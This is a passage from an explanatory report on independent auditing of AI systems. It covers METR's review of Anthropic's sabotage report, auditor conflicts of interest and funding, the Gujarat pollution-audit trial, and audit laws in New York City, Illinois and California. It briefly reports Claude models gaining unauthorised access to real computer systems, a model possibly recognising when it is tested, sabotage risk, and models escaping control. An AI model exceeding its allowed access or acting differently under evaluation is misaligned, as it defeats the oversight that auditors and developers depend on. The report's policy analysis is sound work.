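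The review also changed Anthropic's report. METR's draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new. METR also checked each redaction. It found the redactions justified on balance, but asked Anthropic to summarise some hidden evidence about how far Opus 4's abilities exceeded those of an earlier model. Anthropic then said publicly that it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power with METR. Readers still can't see the estimate, but they know that it exists and that a named outsider considers it adequate. This gain is modest but would be difficult to get any other way.

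METR depended heavily on what Anthropic supplied. It also used its own earlier measurements of Claude's abilities, though it had not made them for this review. It could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, and it might not have noticed if an employee had given a false one. METR therefore tested the reasoning more thoroughly than the facts behind that reasoning.

Similar reviews followed in 2026. METR (2026) assessed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR again considered the risk low but worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence about its behaviour. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic report, on the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic also planned to have METR review three incidents, reported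 in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Reviewing incidents could let investigators compare a company's predictions with what its models did, which the earlier reviews did not allow.

### When a narrow review gives false comfort

METR's conclusion covers only sabotage. Anthropic's report did not address whether Claude could help a novice make a biological weapon or produce politically biased content, so the quotation "outside reviewers rate Claude's risk as low" would be accurate but misleading.

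Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the agreement the White House and large AI companies announced on 29 September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies or what independence requires. Customers might therefore mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs Schellman, which would benefit from stricter rules, but the point is sound. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) had already concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a model is safe in real use.

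The risk that audits give false comfort is a reason to widen them and print their limits prominently. It is a weaker reason to do without them, because an unreviewed company can still advertise its own tests, which may be just as narrow. The case for audits weakens if customers relax their own checks because an outsider has reviewed the product. A hospital that stopped testing its sepsis alerts because an auditor had approved the model elsewhere could end up worse off than one with no audit to rely on, because the results varied so much between sites.

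### Lessons carried between companies

Suppose an outside auditor discovers that too many employees at one AI company can copy its model weights through a forgotten maintenance tool. The auditor can look for similar tools at its next client without naming the first. Internal auditors rarely get this chance, because competitors don't let them inspect their systems.

The two government institutes are well placed to carry methods and fixes from one company to another, since both have tested safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company's account describes them doing so. They may have done it privately, since confidentiality terms would make it hard to discuss in public.

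Outside reviewers can publish comparisons between companies more easily than developers can. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-written summary of a METR report, describes a review that covered several companies. METR found no sign of long-term power-seeking goals in any of the companies' models, but it acknowledged gaps in monitoring and the lack of a standard way to interpret ambiguous behaviour. No single developer could have made that finding about its competitors. The finding does not show, however, that one company became safer because of a mistake at another.

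### Private auditors or government testers

If government institutes can find flaws like those in ChatGPT Agent, a private profession that does the same work may seem unnecessary. Governments have national security expertise that few private firms can match. They also don't need fees from the companies they examine, while private auditors' dependence on such fees is a serious problem.

Brundage and colleagues argue against depending entirely on governments, which may lack the technical skill, staff and speed. Auditors also have to be free from political as well as commercial influence. This concern became more concrete in 2026, when the White House discussed its framework for testing AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re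 Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), AI policy advocates asked the president to release it. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what criteria a model has to meet or whether testers apply them equally to every company.

Private reviewers keep secrets too, but METR at least published its reasoning and its disagreements with Anthropic. Government testing has also depended on companies' consent in practice. Anthropic withheld a later Claude model from UK AISI before release, and the institute could not compel access.

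Private auditors can't compel anything, so several proposals combine private examination with public enforcement. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which favours private verifiers, compares three of them. Under GAAIA, attorneys general could ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter the release of a model that an outside assessment finds unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's would give the government a mainly advisory role.

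Dividing the work between governments and private auditors seems sensible. Governments are best suited to test for weapons-related risks, where the relevant knowledge may be classified, and only they can forbid a release. Private auditors are better placed to examine many companies in detail, including the thousands of ordinary businesses like Larkfield that a national security institute will never visit.

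### From finding an error to preventing harm

Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta. In her view, outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of ...", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The cases above mostly fit this view. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii faced public embarrassment, while OpenAI and Anthropic had invited the testers in and wanted to fix the problems the testers found. Hospitals that kept Epic's first model faced no comparable pressure.

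These cases are also a favourable selection. People remember Gender Shades and the Epic study because the researchers found large errors and published them. Audits that found nothing, missed a fault or produced a report that managers ignored leave much less of a public record. The cases show that outsiders can find errors that developers missed or understated, but not how often a routine audit does so or how much harm it prevents.

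A study of whether outside audits reduce harm would need a comparison group. Researchers could, for example, arrange outside audits at 50 of 100 hospitals, chosen at random, and compare late sepsis treatment and deaths between the two groups over the following years. None of the studies described here did anything like this. For frontier developers, such a trial is close to impossible, because there are few companies and the worst harms have not happened. The case for auditing them has to rest on the errors that reviewers find and on analogies with other industries.

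### Harms that reviews may neglect

Reviewers can also find real errors while missing the ones that matter most to the public. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen et al., Center for Democracy and Technology, September 2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessment could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. Its example is a New York City law on hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

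According to Broadband Breakfast, CDT also noted that industry proposals focus on catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. It warned of "regulatory moats", meaning rules that protect established companies because smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

The frontier reviews fit the criticism quite well. The government testers looked at cyberattacks and biological misuse, and METR looked at sabotage. Independent academics exposed the errors on darker-skinned women, and hospital researchers exposed the missed sepsis cases. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover social harms such as addiction and self-harm, but their summary does not mention discrimination.

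One defence is that confidential audits should concentrate on what nobody else can check. Gender Shades needed only an ordinary customer's access, but no customer can find out whether a developer keeps its model weights secure. Leaving the other checks to outsiders works for software that anyone can buy and test, but it works poorly for a loan model or a tool that ranks job applicants, because a rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot compare it with the others.

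Larkfield's audit has the same gap, since it did not cover whether the agent treats groups of borrowers equally. The bank, the lender and the auditor had reasons for their choices, but no one represented the borrowers when they set the scope.

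## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company under audit usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Philanthropists share the cost of outside assessments of frontier developers, but the developer still decides which assessors get access. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, forbids payment that depends on the findings. Brundage and colleagues support that rule but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still believe that future work depends on a favourable report.

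### Pressure under a flat fee

Suppose Larkfield chose its own auditor and pays it $40,000 whatever the report concludes. The auditor makes $10,000 in profit and hopes to repeat the job in each of the next five years, for another $50,000 in profit. If reporting the fake-note trick raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, reporting it costs the auditor $20,000 on average, twice its profit on this year's audit. The auditor therefore has a financial reason to leave the trick out of the report, even if nobody at Larkfield makes a threat.

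Auditors of frontier developers also worry about losing access. Even a non-profit that charges nothing can't do its work if Wexcombe refuses to show it the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this dependence puts implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings or disclosures that could damage the relationship. Press coverage adds to the pressure, since a developer that gets bad headlines after an assessment has a reason to be less open next time.

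An auditor can also please a client by agreeing to limit its tests, without changing any findings. If Larkfield's auditor had agreed not to attack the chat agent, it could have praised the 300 clean chats in its report and never mentioned payment plans. This is harder to detect than a softened conclusion because the auditor makes the concession before anyone has collected evidence.

Consulting creates a further conflict of interest. If the auditor's firm had designed Larkfield's approval procedure, the auditor would have had to criticise colleagues when reporting that three of 20 changes lacked approval. The consulting fees would also have given the firm more income to lose if Larkfield left.

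Careful auditors also face competition from careless ones. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. The writer has an interest in that conclusion, but an experiment in India found a market where careful auditors had been undercut in much the same way.

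### The Gujarat pollution trial

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules looked fairly strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years and could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

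*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial, covering 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system with four parts:

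- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

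Even a 20% chance of a re-check deters auditors from inventing readings. If each reading is selected independently, the engineers have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of ten invented readings (1 − 0.8^10).

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. The engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as compliant.

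The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants they had been assigned to, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't explain all of the improvement. Some misreporting probably remained, since auditors in the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit.

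Plants in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties if auditors reported accurately. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, and in the year before the trial it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten.

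### How far the trial carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. The size of the effect almost certainly doesn't transfer to AI, but the behaviour of audit firms that worked under both systems is relevant to any market where clients choose their auditors. It suggests that the same auditor can report differently depending on who hires and pays it. Gujarat's old rules are also a warning, because the state's audits were unreliable despite certification, rotation and the threat of striking off.

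The re-checks would be the hardest part to copy for frontier AI. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but competent, honest evaluators might disagree about whether Wexcombe's model could sabotage its successor. Paying auditors for agreeing with a second reviewer could therefore reward conventional opinions.

Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms active in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. If only three organisations can test a model for biological risks and two have ties to Wexcombe, just one is eligible and the assignment can't be random.

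Everyday business systems are closer to the Indian case. A second team could draw another 300 of Larkfield's chats from the same month and compare them with the same ledger. Buyers could also compare an audit's price with its cost, as in the Indian case. Checking 300 chats takes about 50 hours, which costs $5,000 at $100 an hour, so a $3,000 bid for the entire audit would be hard to believe.

The trial can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. They expected the parts to depend on one another. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen.

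### What the reforms after Enron left alone

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in the early 2000s after a large accounting fraud. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client. An auditor that also sells advice to the company it audits can lose far more than the audit fee by writing a critical report.

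The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services auditors could sell to companies they audit, and put auditors of public companies under a new oversight body. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, added rules restricting non-audit work and requiring its disclosure. These changes addressed the problem at Andersen fairly directly.

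The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left auditors dependent on their clients for audit fees. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but the act did not require it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any market, that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that payment by the company under review can bias the result. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. An outright ban on consulting would not remove that kind of pressure, because the company would still be paying for the rating or audit.

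### Safeguards in a small field

Other professions limit how much an auditor can depend on one client. Brundage and colleagues note that a typical limit is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House pledge, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its revenue from each and exceed both limits. Under a 10% limit, a firm charging $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need total revenue of at least $10 million.

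Large accounting firms could meet that requirement easily, while a specialist non-profit might not. But large firms are the most likely to sell a developer other services, so a strict revenue limit could replace one conflict of interest with another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit but don't propose a figure.

Cooling-off periods stop people from moving directly between a company and its auditor. They are meant to apply in both directions, since an auditor who hopes to join the company next year has as much reason to be lenient as one who left it last year. This is a serious drawback in AI, because the people who best understand a developer's systems have often just worked on them, and their knowledge soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, but not as lead auditors.

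Shares are an even more common problem. Suppose a former Wexcombe engineer earns $300,000 a year as an auditor and still holds $2 million of Wexcombe stock. A report that lowered the share price by 5% would cost the engineer $100,000. If the engineer instead had $200,000 in an index fund with 2% of its money in Wexcombe, the same fall would cost $200. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors not to own shares directly in the company they audit, and other team members to disclose any they own. They leave the rules for index funds and similar cases to later work.

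Former employees can't always sell shares in a private company quickly, so some experts would have to stay out even if they wanted to comply. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic went public in November 2026, which should eventually make selling easier for its former staff.

Auditing is hard to separate from consulting when the few experts who could audit the controls also helped invent them. METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. METR's expertise makes it well suited to judge whether such a policy works, but it would also be judging its own idea, which is a conflict even if no developer pays it for consulting.

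AEF-1 requires disclosure of conflicts, including financial dependence. This is the easiest safeguard to adopt because it doesn't exclude any auditors. That is also its main weakness, because if all the available auditors have ties to Wexcombe, readers will know about the ties but still have no better auditor. Disclosure is more useful when it includes the terms of the audit. At present, developers sometimes don't name the evaluators.

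Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors should sign their findings, citing evidence that signatures have improved results in financial auditing. Signing gives one person a reason to check the work, and makes it riskier to sign off on an audit that a subcontractor with a conflict of interest carried out. But the field has so few large clients that an auditor who signs a harsh report may lose a large share of their potential employers.

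Some evaluators want firmer rules. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes conditions for outside evaluators working inside frontier companies. AI companies would not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, or have other significant commercial business with them, and the evaluators would keep full editorial control. The letter also proposes that companies bring in several organisations and let them report where they disagree, which would make it harder for one compliant evaluator to determine the conclusion.

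An accounting firm with a large tax-advice contract at Wexcombe would probably fail the test on other business. The test is reasonable after Enron, but it also favours specialists over larger competitors, and two of those specialists, METR and Transluce, are among the Forum's eight founding members.

These conditions are recommendations, and official requirements are still developing. The White House agreement doesn't define independence, as Desai pointed out. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent the evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be.

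### Other ways to pay

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to having the auditee pay the auditor, but recommend none because there is little evidence on which works best. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. The table compares the main options.

| Who pays | Who would normally choose the auditor | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The company | It has the money and needs the report | The auditor wants to be hired again |
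| Developers jointly, through a levy | A common fund | No single company controls the fee | The contributors may influence the fund |
| An insurer | The insurer, or the company from an approved list | The insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | It has little reason to examine losses it doesn't cover |
| Government | A public agency | It doesn't need developers' fees | Budgets and political priorities change |
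| Philanthropists | The evaluator, if the developer agrees | The evaluator can refuse company money | Donations are uncertain, and access still depends on the developer |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On the 2025 figures they used, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. By Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates, $10 million would pay for at least 16 AAL-1 audits or up to ten AAL-2 audits. Raising the money is therefore less of an obstacle than agreeing on who should control it.

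The fund, rather than the developers, would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could provide the initial money, and that an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It is essential that the Forum not control the non-profit, because if its members appointed the fund's managers, they would collectively be choosing their own auditors.

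Developers disagree about how auditors should be chosen and paid. Fathom compared proposals published in spring 2026 and reports that Anthropic called for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would have each developer hire its own third-party auditor. Fathom considers OpenAI's arrangement the weakest. Fathom isn't neutral, because it promotes government-licensed verifiers, but its criticism fits the evidence from Gujarat.

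Insurers are well suited to buying audits because a lenient report could cost them money. There is a precedent in Germany, where a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that both inspected and insured steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of a family of inspection bodies that now test cars and medical devices.

In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, Kahn (2026) describes how insurers could require audits of the AI used by businesses they cover against interruptions, or require an audit before covering an AI developer. This might work quite well for a lender like Larkfield, because an insurer can use past claims to estimate the losses from wrong balances and improper payment plans.

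The incentive is weaker for catastrophes. If Wexcombe's policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer would bear only 1% of a $10 billion disaster. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI risks are difficult to insure because they may be global and affect many policyholders at once. They also argue for clear liability laws. Without such laws, a developer might not have to pay for the harm and would have little need to insure against it.

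Customers could also pay. Larkfield's bank wants a truthful error rate, so it has a better reason than Larkfield to hire a strict auditor. But the bank might not pay to find out whether the agent treats some borrowers worse than others, unless the unequal treatment threatened its loan.

Philanthropy currently offers the clearest separation from developers' money. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made or directed by frontier companies' employees. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does use a significant amount of free model credits from developers, so their goodwill still matters. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry.

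### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (28 September 2026) recommends that the United States create a federal clearinghouse to assign auditors as a neutral intermediary, so that companies do not choose their own. The clearinghouse would also oversee audit firms, accredit them against minimum standards, and provide steady funding for new entrants. Developers that opted in would pay a fee to finance the system.

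The proposal is partly a response to Supreme Court decisions that, in the Federation's view, weaken the independence and expertise of federal agencies. The clearinghouse would leave the technical work to private auditors but put them under direct government oversight. Political pressure on agencies might therefore affect the clearinghouse too.

Assigning auditors and paying them from industry fees would closely resemble two of the four parts of the Gujarat system. The trial tested all four together, so it supports the clearinghouse most strongly if someone also re-checks a sample of the auditors' work. For AI, a second firm might repeat some of the tests and reread the evidence behind the main conclusions.

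The opt-in fee is the weak point. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution the most, and they could not choose to stay under the old system. A developer with serious problems, however, could decline to join the clearinghouse unless customers, insurers or the law gave it a strong reason to. Neutral assignment would also have to account for expertise, perhaps by choosing at random among firms that are qualified to assess the particular risk and have no conflicts of interest.

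### How AVERI is funded

AVERI, the non-profit that Brundage co-founded and works for, has promoted audits of frontier developers since its public launch in January 2026. Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years until October 2024. AVERI describes itself as a think tank and does not plan to sell audits on a large scale, though it runs pilots and took part in one, the enclave test of Google's model.

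At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years, Kahn reported. The $7.5 million would last about 14 months at the planned rate of spending. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* lists donors including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Halcyon Futures, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. Current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers also gave money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab offered credits for using their models.

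AVERI's conflicts differ from those of an auditor paid by its client. The AI Underwriting Company sells AI insurance and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with, so it may benefit if audits become common. Fathom wants governments to license private verifiers. People from both organisations helped write the frontier auditing proposal, and AVERI staff helped write AEF-1. These interests are a reason to look for support from people with less at stake in the growth of auditing, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

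The gifts from developers' employees are harder to assess. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "would love to see more accountability". That may well be true, but they may also own shares that would lose value after a damaging audit. METR avoids this possible conflict of interest by banning such gifts, but the ban also turns away people who know the companies well.

Brundage also says that no donor provides a majority of AVERI's funding. That could still be true if one donor provided 49%, far above the 10% or 15% at which an auditor's dependence on a client becomes a concern in other professions. If AVERI published the size of each gift, outsiders could judge how freely it could disagree with any one donor.

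## Laws that require outside audits

The factories in Gujarat bought audits because the state required them. Most companies that build or use AI have no such duty, but a few laws now impose one. New York City passed one of the earliest, Local Law 144, in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

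An employer in the city may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

Suppose Larkfield hires in New York and its personnel software chooses which applicants get an interview. The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the software puts forward, and then calculates an impact ratio:

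impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 100 of 200 men (50%) and 60 of 200 women (30%), the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. The auditor repeats the calculation for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these with sex. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

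The city's law sets no minimum ratio. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Larkfield could post its ratio of 0.60 and keep using the software. Under the definitions adopted at the start, the review the law requires is closer to an evaluation than an audit, because the auditor has no requirement to judge the ratio against.

The ratio is also a narrow measure. Software that chose applicants at random would score close to 1.0 for every large group but would be useless for finding good employees. If the software had put forward five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio would again be 0.60, but chance could easily explain the difference. The required calculations leave out age and disability. Employers can also share an audit that pools their data, so Larkfield's own applicants might fare worse than the posted figure suggests,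 just as Epic's sepsis model performed differently at different hospitals.

### Few audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 may not have broken the law. It applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The software's output has to be the only basis for the decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Each employer decides whether its software qualifies. An employer without a posted audit may have no such software, may have decided that its software is exempt, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which.

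*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors, and the interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues blamed industry lobbying for the narrow definition of the software, and argued that publishing results does not stop employers from using biased tools. Sixteen interviews can't establish how common each problem is, but they help explain why the students found so few audits.

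Employers also had a financial reason not to post. The maximum fine for a first violation is $500, but a published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and each day counts separately, so a full year of unlawful use could in theory cost an employer $546,500. A fine that large would deter most employers if they expected the city to catch them.

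Companies had little reason to expect enforcement. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement and found that the city relied mainly on complaints. The responsible department had received two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls did not reach that department. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

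Complaints are a particularly poor way to enforce this law. If Larkfield ignored it completely, applicants would not be told that software had ranked them, so they would not know they had reason to complain.

### Illinois and the developers it covers

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

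The audit duty covers "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including their affiliates' revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Larkfield is exempt because it only buys access to a model. A start-up with revenue of $400 million would also be exempt, however dangerous its model. Wexcombe, the fictional frontier developer, counts as covered here.

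The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must hire an independent auditor every year starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before then, which would let developers find problems while the audit is still optional.

Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, covered developers must file a yearly disclosure statement from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. This avoids one of New York City's problems, because anyone can look for the audit of a company on the list. A company that wrongly considers itself exempt would still be missing, but there are few companies of this size and most are well known.

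### Who may audit, and what they may see

The engrossed text sets four conditions for the auditor:

- It must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor's pay may not depend on the findings.

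An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in outside specialists. It would have more trouble with the second condition, because frontier AI still lacks criteria as detailed as the standards accountants have for financial statements. The first auditors will have to decide much of what those criteria should be.

The text does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not. The text also does not require developers to change auditors after a few years, and it does not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

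The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to review materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but an auditor who can't keep copies will struggle to show a second auditor the evidence for a conclusion.

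The text does not mention access to the model itself. If Wexcombe says it ran a biological test before release, one auditor might check only the test logs. Another might argue that rerunning the test is reasonably necessary. The Act could therefore produce audits that have the same legal status but provide quite different levels of assurance.

### What the auditor concludes and who can read it

The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties. If there are material deviations, the report must describe and explain them and may recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The auditor sets out its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the results. These requirements are much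 closer to a full audit than the ratio New York City requires.

The scope of the audit is less clear. The engrossed text limits it to the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Levi and colleagues say the audit in the signed law covers the developer's obligations under the Act more generally. If the audit is limited to that section, an auditor would not have to check whether Wexcombe reported a serious incident within the required 72 hours.

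Different readers get different versions of the report under the engrossed text:

| Reader | What the reader gets |
|---|---|
| The developer | The full report, which it must keep for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years |
| The public | A summary and a redacted copy, within 30 days of the developer receiving the report |
| The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency | The redacted copy, and access to the report "with redactions" on request |

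Nobody outside the developer and the audit firm has an express right to the unredacted report, so state officials would normally see the same redacted version as everyone else. The text does exempt any unredacted copy held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters must have thought the state might obtain one, perhaps during a lawsuit.

This is a serious weakness because a developer may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. Suppose the auditor finds that too many Wexcombe employees can copy the model weights. Wexcombe would have good reason to hide the details from thieves, but removing those details would also keep the attorney general from judging how bad the problem was or whether Wexcombe had fixed it. METR checked whether the redactions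 in Anthropic's sabotage report were justified, but the Illinois text does not require auditors to do this.

### Penalties and the price of an audit

Levi and colleagues explain that under the signed law, a developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million each time after that. The engrossed text applies the same penalties to a developer that breaks its own safety framework or misleads the public about it, and only the attorney general can sue.

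The first penalty would be at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and negligible for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit starts at roughly the same price, so a developer that skipped a thorough audit once might save money even if it paid the maximum fine.

Few large companies are likely to do this openly, since customers and investors would notice. A more realistic risk is that developers buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the Act, because the published text sets no minimum level of assurance.

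### Auditing a company against its own framework

An Illinois auditor works mainly from the "frontier AI framework", which the developer writes. It must describe how the developer handles ten matters, such as deciding which abilities would make a model dangerous, reducing those dangers, guarding unreleased weights and managing models that it uses only internally. The engrossed text lets the developer decide how strict to be.

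Suppose Wexcombe measures how much its model raises novices' success rate in completing the steps of making a pathogen. Its framework allows a release unless the increase exceeds 40 percentage points, while a rival's framework sets the limit at five. Wexcombe releases a model that adds 30 points, and the rival releases one that adds six. A competent auditor would report that Wexcombe complied with its framework and the rival violated its own, although on this measure Wexcombe's model is far more dangerous.

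Vague promises are even harder to audit. If Wexcombe's framework requires only "appropriate testing before release", an auditor can rarely find a violation. The developer may also loosen its framework if a limit becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by promising more.

An audit of this kind is still useful because outside experts can read the public framework and criticize a 40-point limit as reckless, but they cannot check for themselves whether Wexcombe respects it. Lawmakers would also have struggled to write a numerical limit that stayed sensible as models and tests changed. Standards bodies can revise their limits more easily, and the framework must already describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If those standards come to include minimum limits,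 auditors will have a firmer basis for their assessments than the company's own choices.

The Act also has a narrow subject, "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. An Illinois audit will therefore not cover whether a model treats loan applicants fairly.

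### California and New York State

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York State followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing a core template, in which large developers publish a framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. Levi and colleagues note that California allows 15 days for an incident report, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

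SB 53 requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. It doesn't require them to use any, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

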